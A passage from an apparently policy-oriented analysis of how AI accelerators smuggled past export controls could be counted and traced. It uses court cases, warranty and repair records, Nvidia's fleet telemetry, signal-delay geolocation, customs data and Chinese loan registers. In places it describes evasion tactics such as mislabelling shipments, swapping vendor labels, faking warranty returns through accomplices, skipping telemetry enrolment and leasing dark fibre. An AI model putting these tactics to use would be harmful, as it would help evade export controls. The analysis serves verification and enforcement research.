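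The permits should give Malaysia a record of AI chips that leave lawfully. They won't cover chips that arrive and stay, or servers that one Malaysian company sells to another. An inspector would still need to compare the permits with import records to estimate how many chips are in the country.

They also won't record a smuggler who misdescribes the goods. On 15 October 2026 customs officers at Malaysia's main airport inspected a shipment declared as electric components and found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, or roughly $400,000 each. The shipment was in transit from one Asian country to another without a permit, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Officials believe the same syndicate was behind five smuggling attempts, including 72 servers that customs seized at the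 airport in June.

In these cases the permit rule mattered mainly because it made the re-export unlawful. Only a physical inspection revealed the servers, and a search of the declarations for servers would have missed this shipment.

### The American cases

In November 2025, US prosecutors announced charges against four people over a smaller route through Malaysia and Thailand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) names them as Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen. Ho and Li owned Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never taken part in a property deal and that allegedly bought the chips.

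The group allegedly exported 400 of Nvidia's older A100 accelerators to China in two exports between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more, involving 50 H200s and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s. Prosecutors say the group falsified paperwork, invented contracts and lied about the destination. It also received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

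An estate agent ordering AI accelerators is about as clear a mismatch as BIS's example of a bakery ordering lasers. But a customer check would probably not have helped here, because prosecutors say the supplier was part of the scheme. Raymond ran the Alabama electronics company that sold Ho the accelerators. A supplier further up the chain would have seen an ordinary purchase by an American electronics company.

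The Justice Department announced a much larger case in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 accelerators between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million came from China to pay for the scheme. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026.

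Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in connection with the same network. They allege that Gong and his associates bought accelerators through intermediaries who claimed that the customers were in the United States or in countries to which exports didn't need a licence, and that workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. If that is right, the sellers' files and the shipping papers described the same boxes as different products, and a search by product name would not have connected the two sets of records.

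The Florida and Texas schemes both involved buying chips inside the United States. A domestic sale requires no export filing, so the seller may ask fewer questions than Dell or Super Micro would ask a buyer in Singapore. The smuggler may write the first document that names a foreign destination.

In a fourth American case, the seller and the chip designer seem to have stopped the alleged plan. In March 2026, prosecutors in Georgia charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to send servers to China through Thailand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* explains how the alleged plan failed.

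English ordered 750 servers from a Californian hardware company in October 2023 for about $170 million, supposedly for a Thai firm. Six hundred of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

While the seller was preparing a compliance review, English asked it by email to include Zheng and Kelly in the conversation. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai firm was on the list. In early February, the chip designer tried to verify the end user in Thailand and could not. The sale was never completed.

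In April 2024, English allegedly tried to order another 500 servers from the same seller, with a second Thai company as the end user and another signed certificate. That deal failed too. It seems odd that the seller was still dealing with him, although the Justice Department doesn't say what checks the seller made the second time.

The defendants' messages also show that company documents can be poor evidence. In June 2023 Kelly told the others that somebody needed more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue. English replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier.

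### How the cases came to light

| Case | Record allegedly false | Who held it | What exposed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia, Singapore | End-user statements | Dell, Super Micro and Asus | Anonymous tip | 15 months from the first alleged lie to the raids |
| Airport seizure, Malaysia | Description of the goods | Malaysian customs | Physical inspection | Caught before re-export |
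| Janford Realtor, Florida | Export papers and contracts | US authorities and the companies involved | First lead not announced | 26 months from the start of the alleged conspiracy to the arrests |
| Hao Global, Texas | Shipping papers (guilty plea) | Carriers and US authorities | First lead not announced | About a year from the first exports to the plea |
| Thai orders, Georgia | Destination and end-user certificates | The server seller | Seller's questions and the chip designer's check | Under four months from the first order; 29 months to the arrests |

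The Georgia case is the only one of these in which a company's customer check is known to have blocked the sale. The check worked because the designer itself tried to confirm the end user in Thailand rather than relying on the signed certificate alone. The sale was worth $170 million, and a designer is unlikely to check every order for ten servers as carefully.

The Aperia case depended on an informant, who came forward after Aperia's suppliers had allegedly received false statements for 15 months. A treaty body could encourage informants with rewards and protection, but it couldn't design an inventory that relies on them coming forward.

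Bank records appear in several cases, but there is no sign that they prompted any of the investigations. They seem more useful for showing who paid once investigators have a name. In the Florida case, for example, the wire transfers from China are evidence of who wanted the accelerators, and a property company's bank could conceivably have noticed them. After the raids in Singapore, police used bank statements to trace money.

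No customs database is known to have exposed a scheme either, although customs officers made the Malaysian seizures. Nor has anyone announced that comparing two companies' serial-number lists exposed one. This doesn't prove that such comparisons don't work, because investigators often keep their methods secret and nobody may have compared the lists regularly.

In the Aperia and Georgia cases, the alleged lies concerned the end user or destination. The sellers had no reason to misstate how many servers they sold or what was in them. If those details are accurate, the sellers' files could still help an inspector work out how many accelerators are missing. This would be harder in the Malaysian and Texas cases, because the papers also misdescribed the goods.

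The times in the table are weak evidence of how quickly diversion usually comes to light, because they cover only schemes that somebody caught, including the Super Micro case with its replica servers. Prosecutors also prefer cases in which they have good documents and can arrest the suspects, so the charges may underrepresent smugglers who hide their activities well or live in China.

For the same reason, the prosecutions can't narrow Epoch AI's guess that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light. More charges in 2026 could mean more smuggling, better policing or just the slow progress of cases that began in 2023. The random tracing that Avellar and Grunewald propose would estimate the rate better, because it would pick chips without regard to suspicion. If inspectors traced 1,000 exported accelerators chosen at random and couldn't account for 50, they could estimate that 5% were missing,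 though they would still have to find out how many had been smuggled and how many were just badly recorded.

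## Warranty, repair and software records

The sales record for a server usually stops changing once the customer has paid, but the server still needs repairs and software. Each time its operator asks for help or downloads an update, another company may learn that the server exists and perhaps where it is. Unlike an invoice, a fault report normally comes from the people running the server.

### Contacts after the sale

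Several ordinary events can bring a sold chip back to the attention of the companies that made it.

| Event | What the company usually logs | Who holds the record | How a customer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty registration | Server serial number, owner, sometimes the site | Server maker | Skip it |
| Fault ticket | Server serial number, error log, contact, site | Server maker, or chip designer under a direct support contract | Diagnose the fault in-house |
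| Return | Serial numbers of the faulty part and its replacement, delivery address | Server maker, then chip designer | Use spares or an independent repairer |
| On-site service | Site address, technician's report | Server maker or its contractor | Employ technicians |
| Driver or firmware download | Network address, time, sometimes an account | Chip designer or server maker | Get a copy from somebody else |
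| Paid software licence | Account, number of licences, sometimes chip serial numbers | Chip designer or reseller | Use free software |
| Telemetry | Serial numbers, health readings, network address | Chip designer | Leave the software off |

Of these records, a technician's visit is the best evidence, because someone with no stake in the customer's paperwork goes to the address and opens the machine. Registration is much weaker evidence because customers can often skip it and still claim later, since warranty cover often starts from the date of sale.

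Download logs reveal the least of these records. Nvidia lets anyone download its data-centre drivers, so its web logs will contain a network address and a time but often no name. The address gives the rough location of the computer that downloaded the file. A large operator can download one copy and install it on a thousand servers from an internal store, and a smuggler can download it through a rented machine in another country. Downloading firmware for a whole server more often requires a support account, which has a name attached.

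Nvidia licenses its AI Enterprise software per accelerator, so a customer with 800 licences probably has at least 800 accelerators, unless it bought licences ahead of its hardware. Nvidia has also bundled the software with some H100 cards and required the card's serial number to activate it. Activation links a particular card to a named user, who may have bought it through two resellers. But customers can also run AI models well on free software, so these records don't cover everyone who uses the chips.

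### One warranty return

Suppose accelerator AC-5503 fails in the hypothetical server SV-2041. A Dutch trading company bought the server, an Irish leasing company owns it, and a Brazilian cloud company runs it in Thailand. The Brazilian company's engineers open a ticket with the server maker and give the server's serial number, the error log, a contact and the address of the data centre.

The server maker checks the serial number to see whether the warranty is still valid. Nvidia accelerators normally have a three-year warranty, and Nvidia usually replaces defective ones within that period, according to unnamed sources in *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg.

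The server maker also has to decide whether the Brazilian company may claim under the warranty, since the sales file names the Dutch one. Each maker sets its own rules. Dell has long let a new owner take over a system's warranty if someone records the transfer with the company, so its support file can include a resale that isn't in its sales file. If a maker covers only the original buyer, a second owner has no reason to contact it.

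Nvidia's terms for its own web shop are stricter, though companies don't equip data centres from it. The *Terms of Sale* (2025) give buyers 30 days to return hardware. Otherwise, Nvidia sells it "as is" unless separate terms for the product provide a warranty. Buyers promise that they are not buying for resale, so a second owner has little basis for a claim. Nvidia won't take back hardware bought through another channel, and under a rule like that, the Brazilian company would have to go to the server maker.

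If the server maker accepts the claim, it sends a replacement, AC-9120, to Thailand, perhaps with a technician. Its file now links both accelerators to a server, a site and a date. The server maker then sends AC-5503 to Nvidia for repair or credit. Nvidia logs the serial number and the fault but may never see the Thai address, because the parcel came from the server maker's repair centre.

A smuggler could misuse the same process. If AC-5503 had been running in Shanghai, its owner could post it to an accomplice in Thailand, who would open the ticket and hand the chip to the courier. The return would look normal in every file, but it would prove only that the chip was in Thailand on the day the courier collected it. A ticket that a technician closed on site is therefore much more useful to an inspector than one that a customer closed by post.

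### Returns expected from 10,000 chips

The share of a country's hardware that these records could cover depends on how often accelerators fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where technicians physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 accelerators would replace 45 a year. The estimate is based on about five replacements a year, so the true rate could easily be half or double 0.45%.

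Meta's 2024 paper on training its Llama 3 model suggests a much higher number. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 148 unexpected interruptions from faulty accelerators and another 72 from faults in the accelerators' memory. At that rate there would be about 1,490 faults a year, or 9 for every 100 accelerators, so 10,000 accelerators would have about 900.

Many of Meta's 900 would never lead to a return, because a restart can clear some faults and one bad accelerator can stop a training run more than once. The Illinois figure is the better guide because it counts actual replacements, although chips in a university centre may be under less strain than chips training a large model. Between 50 and a few hundred returns a year seems reasonable to expect.

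Each return ticket identifies the server, so it also gives some information about the other seven accelerators in it. With eight to a server, 10,000 accelerators fill 1,250 servers. Forty-five returns a year would involve at most 3.6% of the servers, or about 11% over a three-year warranty. Even if operators filed claims for all 900 of the faults at Meta's rate, and the faults fell at random, only about half the servers would appear in warranty records in a year.

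### Customers who report no faults

Even at the lower rate, a customer with 10,000 accelerators should return about 45 a year, so a year with no returns can't be luck. At the same rate, a customer with 80 accelerators should average 0.36 returns a year and has about a 70% chance of making none. An inspector therefore learns almost nothing from a lack of returns by small customers, who are also the hardest to trace by other means.

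If a big customer makes no warranty or repair requests, that needs explaining, but many explanations are innocent. Large operators keep spare accelerators to get a server working again within hours. They may let broken ones pile up and return them in batches, often from a central depot. The record then shows the depot's address for chips that failed in several countries. Some operators employ their own repair staff. Others run hardware that is out of warranty, or have servers in storage until a building is ready.

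A return that contradicts the sales file is more useful than a missing return. If one company bought an accelerator and an unrelated company sends it back, somebody resold it, and the server maker can ask who. The maker could check every return this way with very little extra work, because it looks up the serial number anyway.

### The repair trade in China

Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, so their owners use other repair companies. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing two of these companies in Shenzhen, that about a dozen small companies in China offered repairs. The two companies worked mostly on H100s, which the United States had banned from sale in China before the chip was launched. Repairing them is legal under Chinese law, but the people Reuters spoke to did not want attention from the US or Chinese government.

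One company had fixed Nvidia's gaming chips for 15 years before it turned to AI chips in late 2024. It was soon repairing up to 500 a month and testing them in a room that could hold 256 servers, under conditions like those in a customer's data centre. The other had switched from renting out accelerators and could repair up to 200 a month. The work ranged from replacing fans to finding faults in circuit boards and memory.

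Together, the two companies could therefore handle about 8,400 repairs a year. It is tempting to work backwards from this to the number of chips in China, but the answer depends almost entirely on the failure rate:

- At the Illinois rate of 0.45%, 8,400 repairs a year imply nearly 1.9 million chips, which is above even the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled computing power.
- At Meta's rate of 9%, they imply about 93,000.
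- The repairers themselves said that an accelerator generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which implies only 17,000 to 42,000.

These figures leave out the other ten or so companies and are calculated as if both shops were working at full capacity. The repairs also include A100s, which Chinese buyers could get legally for more than two years before the ban. So the repair trade is good evidence that many restricted chips are running in China, but it does little to narrow estimates of how many.

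Lack of support from Nvidia makes smuggled chips more expensive to run, but repair prices suggest that they are still useful. Jensen Huang has argued that they are a dead end without that support, and an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". One repair shop charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) a chip. A server with eight H20s, the weaker accelerator that Nvidia designed for China, cost more than 1 million yuan, or at least 125,000 yuan a chip. Fixing an H100 cost no more than about a sixth of that, and the owner kept a chip better suited to training.

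The repairers presumably keep some records, at least so that they can return the right chip to each customer. Records listing customers' names and chip serial numbers would be very useful to anyone counting accelerators in China. Nvidia and US officials cannot demand them, but a Chinese government that had joined a treaty could.

### Nvidia's fleet software

Telemetry could cover far more chips than repair records do, because working chips can send data every day. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that would let a data-centre operator monitor all its accelerators from one dashboard. The company presented it as a maintenance tool for finding hot, idle or failing chips, and stressed that it was optional. Reuters reported that the software could also show roughly which country a chip was in, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking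 tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*.

Nvidia receives no data from a server until the customer enrols it. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, an administrator logs in to an Nvidia account, creates an enrolment code, installs a small program called an agent on each server and runs a command containing the code. The server appears on the dashboard within about five minutes. From then on, the agent reports the server's hardware, software, temperature, power consumption and workload. The agent can't change anything on the server, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it sends.

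In practice, whoever controls a server's operating system decides whether to enrol it in the service. Nvidia offers the service free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. In the invented example, the Brazilian company could enrol the Thai servers without asking their Irish owner, unless the lease forbade it. The service also lets a cloud company and its tenant manage separate alerts for the same machines, so Nvidia's account data may sometimes show who rents a server, which sales files rarely do.

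On Blackwell chips such as the B200 and on the newer Vera Rubin generation, the agent collects a reading signed with the chip's device key. An Nvidia server checks the signature and firmware daily, or whenever the customer asks. H100s and H200s can enrol but don't get this check. Nvidia later added the older A100, according to the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. Most of the smuggling charges involve these older chips, which the service identifies only by serial numbers it reads through software on the customer's own machine.

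Since version 1.5, a customer has been able to request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, so an auditor can be confident that the customer didn't edit it afterwards. But the customer decides which servers to enrol, and can filter a report by group or tag. An operator with 10,000 accelerators could enrol 8,000 and hand over a genuine report on those. The auditor would have to compare the report with the server makers' sales files to notice the other 2,000.

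Until Nvidia fixed a bug in version 1.3, the service displayed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. The duplicates could have caused counting errors or led an auditor to accuse an honest customer of copying serial numbers, as smugglers reportedly did with Super Micro's servers. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, and the customer can change this period, so an investigator who arrives two years after a diversion may find no records.

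Nvidia has recently moved towards making the service mandatory for some cloud companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that, by early November 2026, cloud companies in the region had to register with the service to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Stanciuc's (2026) *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* notes that Bloomberg described the broader compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

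Some sellers seem willing to adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm that sells servers in Malaysia. He said his company would adopt the software if promising to use it helped customers get approval for chips, although he worried that the new US rules were "vilifying an entire region".

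Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 accelerators. That is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly bought, and about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's worldwide count, which includes other designers' chips. The new requirement should raise the number considerably, but it doesn't apply to American cloud companies, or to universities, manufacturers and anyone else who doesn't rent out computing power. A smuggler's front company might avoid the requirement by no longer describing itself as a cloud company.

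### Locating a chip by signal delay

Customers used to record their servers' locations in Fleet Intelligence by assigning the servers to named zones, so a customer could enter a false location. The agent has assigned the zones automatically since version 1.4.1, but Nvidia doesn't explain how in its release notes. Measuring signal delay would be a better check because it doesn't depend on anything the customer enters. Reuters' sources said in 2025 that Nvidia's software would estimate location from the time taken to communicate with Nvidia's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the software as already doing this, but Nvidia doesn't describe the method in its user guide or release notes.

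A server at a known place, called a landmark, times the chip's signed reply. The speed of light limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Each millisecond of round-trip time allows for a distance of at most 150 kilometres. The true distance is normally much shorter, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and rarely take a straight route.

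If a landmark in Bangkok gets a correct reply from AC-5503 after four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. It could be in Thailand or a neighbouring country, but not in Shanghai, which is about 2,900 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. A slow reply proves very little about where the chip is. If the reply took 60 milliseconds, the chip might be in Shanghai, or it might be in Bangkok with a poor connection.

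It may be better to ask customers to prove that their chips are at the declared location than to try to detect chips in China. A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply, but a delayed reply fails to prove the declared location and gives an inspector a reason to visit. If the declared location is Bangkok, someone there can't answer in the chip's place, because only the chip holds the key.

The method is imprecise because the measured delay includes the time the chip takes to sign its reply. An unexplained delay of one millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the possible range. Singapore is much closer than that to the data centres of Johor, in southern Malaysia, so a delay check would struggle to show that a server had moved from one to the other, as the servers in the Aperia case allegedly did. It could still show that the server had not gone on to China.

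Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler might lease dark fibre (spare cable that carries no public traffic) to make a distant chip respond faster than usual. This would defeat a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays. It would not defeat one that relies only on the speed of light, but such a system needs landmarks close to the chips, or honest customers will fail the check too. They also warn that someone who took control of a landmark could falsify the timings directly. They propose a dense network of landmarks near the riskiest countries and a central register of where each chip should be.

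They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The upper figure is less than 0.01% of Nvidia's annual revenue, so expense is not a convincing reason to refuse. They rate the method as highly effective and not invasive. Bills before Congress would require location checks of some kind.

Delay checks work only on chips that are switched on and connected. Company-1's servers allegedly went from a warehouse to China without running in Southeast Asia, so no landmark would have received a reply from them. The missing replies would have been informative if Super Micro had expected every server to reply within, say, three months of delivery. Replicas could not have replied either. Such a deadline would need exceptions for buildings that open late and for customers who keep sensitive machines off the internet, and smugglers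 would claim both exceptions.

### Kill switches and China's questions about the H20

Some buyers worry about software that reports a chip's location to an American company, and in 2025 the Chinese government did too. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that Chinese officials summoned Nvidia in late July to discuss US efforts on location tracking and other alleged security risks in the H20. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, wanted to know whether the chip had a backdoor, a hidden means of access. The US government had only just let Nvidia resume H20 sales. Days after the summons, a senior US official confirmed that the government was discussing changes to chips' software or hardware that would make them easier to locate.

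Nvidia responded by rejecting both backdoors and kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Some American commentators and policymakers had proposed kill switches for exported chips to limit misuse. In a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argued that hackers would find and use any such feature. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* that the company said again in December that neither it nor anyone else could disable its chips remotely.

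The argument is strong against kill switches, because an attacker who found the switch could shut down hospitals' and banks' computers along with smugglers'. It is much weaker against location checks, which need only a signed reply and give nobody control of the chip. Nvidia evidently accepts this difference, since it now requires location checks but still refuses kill switches. Without a kill switch, Nvidia could not turn off chips that Fleet Intelligence showed to be in China, but it could probably work out how they got there, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out.

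Nvidia's other defence was that customers choose to install the software and can read its code. Making the software compulsory for foreign neoclouds undermines the claim that customers have a choice. A cloud company in Malaysia can still refuse to install it, but may then have to go without new chips.

A government that distrusts Nvidia might accept the same software if the reports did not go to Nvidia. The agent can write its readings to a local file or send them to any compatible server, according to documentation that Nvidia (2026) published with the code. A treaty body could therefore collect the inventory without routing it through an American company. It would still need Nvidia's certificates to check that the chips were genuine and would have to trust that Nvidia had not kept copies of the private keys.

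## Customs data, loan registers and company filings

Customs officers also record AI servers when they collect duty on them, banks when they accept them as security for loans, and tax offices when they tax their sale. Neither the chip designer nor the server maker wrote these records, so an investigator can use them to check the sellers' files. In November 2026, reporters used a Shanghai bank's paperwork to identify a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that the rack's maker says it had sold to a customer in Malaysia.

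### Customs declarations

When goods enter a country, the importer or its agent files a declaration. It normally names the sender and the importer, and gives the date, port, country of origin, weight, quantity, value, tariff code and a short description. Customs officers use it mainly to work out the duty and decide which boxes to open. Declarations don't usually have a field for serial numbers, although the packing list may include them.

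Many countries keep customs declarations confidential, but others make some of the data available. Companies such as ImportGenius collect shipment records and sell access to them, mainly to businesses that want to find suppliers or watch competitors. US law makes the cargo lists of arriving ships public but not those of aircraft, and AI servers often travel by air because weeks at sea would tie up a lot of money. Company-level records for India, Vietnam, Indonesia, Mexico and several South American countries are widely sold. Singapore, Japan and the EU countries generally keep theirs secret, and US export filings are also confidential.

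Trade data from either the exporting or the importing country can reveal a shipment. C4ADS found trade records of a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The same company had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing. These records are unusually good evidence because they cover both the import and the export in a possible diversion. But without serial numbers, nobody can tell whether the servers sent to Beijing were the ones from Taiwan.

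Customs data can also show business relationships that companies won't discuss. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026), a Reuters story, describes ImportGenius records of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported between 2024 and 2026. The suppliers included a unit of the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, which declined to say whether Megaspeed was a customer.

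A declaration records only a border crossing, so customs data won't show later sales within the country.

### Tariff codes and declared values

Almost every country sorts goods by the same six-digit codes, from a list called the Harmonized System. The list has no separate code for AI accelerators, which share codes with much cheaper hardware.

| What crosses the border | Likely code | What else has the same code |
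|---|---|---|
| A packaged chip without a board | 8542.31, processors and controllers | Chips for phones, cars and washing machines |
| An accelerator card or board | 8473.30, computer parts, or 8471.80, other computer units | Memory modules and gaming cards |
| A server | 8471.50, processing units | Ordinary servers and desktop computers |
| A complete rack | 8471.50, or 8471.49, computer systems | Office computer systems |

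Importers sometimes choose different customs codes for the same product. Countries can add digits to subdivide a code, but they do so differently, so comparisons between countries usually have to rely on the first six digits.

Declared value per kilogram is a better filter. A 72-chip rack costs about $3.2 million, judging by Megaspeed's imports, and weighs about 1,500 kilograms, so it is worth more than $2,000 a kilogram. An ordinary server that costs $10,000 and weighs 25 kilograms is worth $400 a kilogram. Sorting declarations by value per kilogram should therefore put most honestly declared AI hardware near the top.

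A shipment's price doesn't show which accelerators it contains. A $3.2 million shipment could be one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or ten or eleven servers with more than 80 older H200s in total and roughly half the computing power. The quantity may not identify the chips either, because one importer may count racks and another trays or chips. Declared values can also be wrong, because related companies may set prices with tax in mind and smugglers will choose whatever figure attracts the least attention.

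The description is often the most useful field because some importers enter the product's name, but a smuggler can enter anything. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 AI servers described as "electric components".

### Tracing a rack from Shanghai to Malaysia

The trace began with a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank to Shanghai Shuoyao, a Chinese company that offered a GB300 NVL72 as collateral. The GB300 NVL72 is an Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra accelerators and 36 ordinary processors, and sending one to China has always required a US licence. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, says the lender's filings from November 2026 included the rack's serial number. The rack was at the Yangtze River Delta Project, the Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's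 founder, Alice Huang.

Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, reports that Bloomberg's reporters then looked up the number in a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the maker. Up to that point, they had received no help from any company that had handled the rack. Gigabyte declined to tell them who first bought it, citing company policy.

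Bloomberg published the story on Friday 27 November. On Monday, Gigabyte's spokesman, Vincent Liu, said the company had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made in late 2025 to a Malaysian customer, which he did not name. He said the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai and that Gigabyte did not know how it got there.

| Record | Who wrote it | What it supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Loan filing | Lender, with details from the borrower | Serial number, borrower, site in Shanghai |
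| Warranty database | Probably the maker | Model and maker |
| Sales file | Gigabyte | First buyer's country and the date of sale; Gigabyte kept the name to itself |

AFP's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) reports more cautiously that Gigabyte was still investigating whether the rack in Shanghai was the one it had shipped. This caution is reasonable because whoever typed the serial number into the loan document could have copied it from another machine. The bank had good reason to check that its collateral existed, but no outside inspector is known to have seen the rack. The number also seems to identify the rack rather than its parts, so it doesn't prove that all 72 accelerators are still inside.

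Even if the match is right, neither the loan filing nor Gigabyte's sales file shows how the rack moved between leaving Gigabyte in late 2025 and appearing in the filings in November 2026. The customer may have sent it to China, or sold it in good faith to somebody who did. The customer's own sales records would help to settle this, as would Malaysia's export permits, which have covered such chips since July 2025. The rack weighs 1.5 tonnes, and Jensen Huang once claimed that racks of this kind were too big to smuggle. A carrier that moved it probably has a record of it, though perhaps under another description.

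Gigabyte says the rack was a sample that it shipped under the required export licence, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Gigabyte has not published the licence, which may have been a Taiwanese permit, since the United States did not yet require one for most sales to Malaysia. A customer that planned to buy fifty racks might well want to test one first, though a sample worth about $3 million sounds odd.

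Gigabyte also believes it later sent the same customer more small shipments. It requires written assurances against diversion and says it would stop supplying the customer if it found a breach. It now plans to check customers' origins and shareholders as well. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) notes that serial numbers often help only after the fact. Gigabyte already had this server's number, but nothing prompted it to search until Bloomberg found the number in Shanghai.

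The $14 million loan was more than four times the likely price of the rack. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware can resell for one and a half to two times the maker's price, but even double would be only about $6.5 million. The bank must have had other security or accepted a very generous valuation. If the other security included more servers, Shuoyao had more than the single rack described in the news reports.

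### China's register of secured loans

When a bank lends against servers, the borrower could pledge the same servers to another bank or sell them. Machines usually have no title records that a lender can check, as land does. China deals with this problem through an online register run by its central bank's credit reference centre.

The lender normally files the entry, which names the borrower, describes the collateral and can attach documents such as an equipment list. If two lenders have registered claims on the same machine, Chinese law generally gives priority to whoever registered first. A lender that doesn't register may be unable to enforce its claim against a third party who acted in good faith. Leasing companies also register their equipment, because an innocent buyer might otherwise be able to keep a server that the lessee had no right to sell. Other lenders can search by the borrower's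 name before they agree to a loan. The centre doesn't verify the entries, so a filing is evidence of what the lender and borrower claimed but doesn't confirm that the hardware exists.

The lender therefore wants a precise description of the hardware, and a serial number is about as precise as a description can be. The borrower supplies it to get the loan. Listing restricted hardware also carries little obvious legal risk in China, where selling export-controlled chips is not illegal, according to Epoch AI. Borrowers may also not have expected foreign reporters to read the filings.

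Some lenders with government ties have accepted such hardware. Shanghai Kezhan, another company at the Yangtze River Delta site, borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Kezhan described a server with Blackwell chips and listed 32 servers with H200s. *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in a Shanghai Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a third company, Shanghai Longjie, borrowed 200 million yuan against Super Micro and Dell servers with Nvidia's older Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted chips to the site.

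### Counting servers in the register

Reuters examined dozens of entries for companies linked to Alice Huang, many of them for hardware at the same Shanghai site. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) reports up to 764 servers and "modules" worth $270 million in total, plus $31 million of networking equipment. Century Litong, a server rental company and one of Nvidia's preferred cloud partners, leased up to 512 of the servers in deals from May to December 2024. The other 252 items were modules that a related company pledged to Ping An Bank in April 2026 for a $70 million loan, without disclosing where they were.

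Reuters says the records don't establish whether the servers contained banned chips, or when and how they entered China. One entry allows a reasonable guess at the type of chip, because it lists 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, or 1,024 processors, and total computing power of "989 PFLOPs". A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, so the total works out to about 966 trillion per chip. Nvidia's published figure for the H100 at a common level of precision is 989 trillion, which suggests that whoever wrote the entry rounded 1,024 chips to a thousand.

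But two other Nvidia chips, the H200 and the H800, have the same figure. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections to other chips. Nvidia made it for China and could sell it there until the United States tightened its rules in late 2023. The leasing deals date from 2024, but the servers could be older, so a company could have bought H800s legally and then used them to raise money. A serial number would show which chip a server contains, because it would lead to the server maker's parts list.

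The word "module" is also ambiguous. The 252 modules were valued at about $70 million, or nearly $280,000 each, which is far too much for one accelerator but about right for a server with eight. If each module was such a server, the entry covers about 2,000 accelerators, but reading "module" as a single chip would give a count of only 252.

The same hardware can also be counted twice. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) warns that the values don't necessarily represent separate purchases. A company can lease a server, buy it at the end of the lease and then pledge it to a bank, which would produce two entries for one machine. Besides the 128 servers valued at up to $450,000 each, Reuters describes another transaction for 128 servers worth $57 million, or about $445,000 each. These may be two batches from one large order, but the quantities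 and prices are so similar that an outsider would want serial numbers before adding them together.

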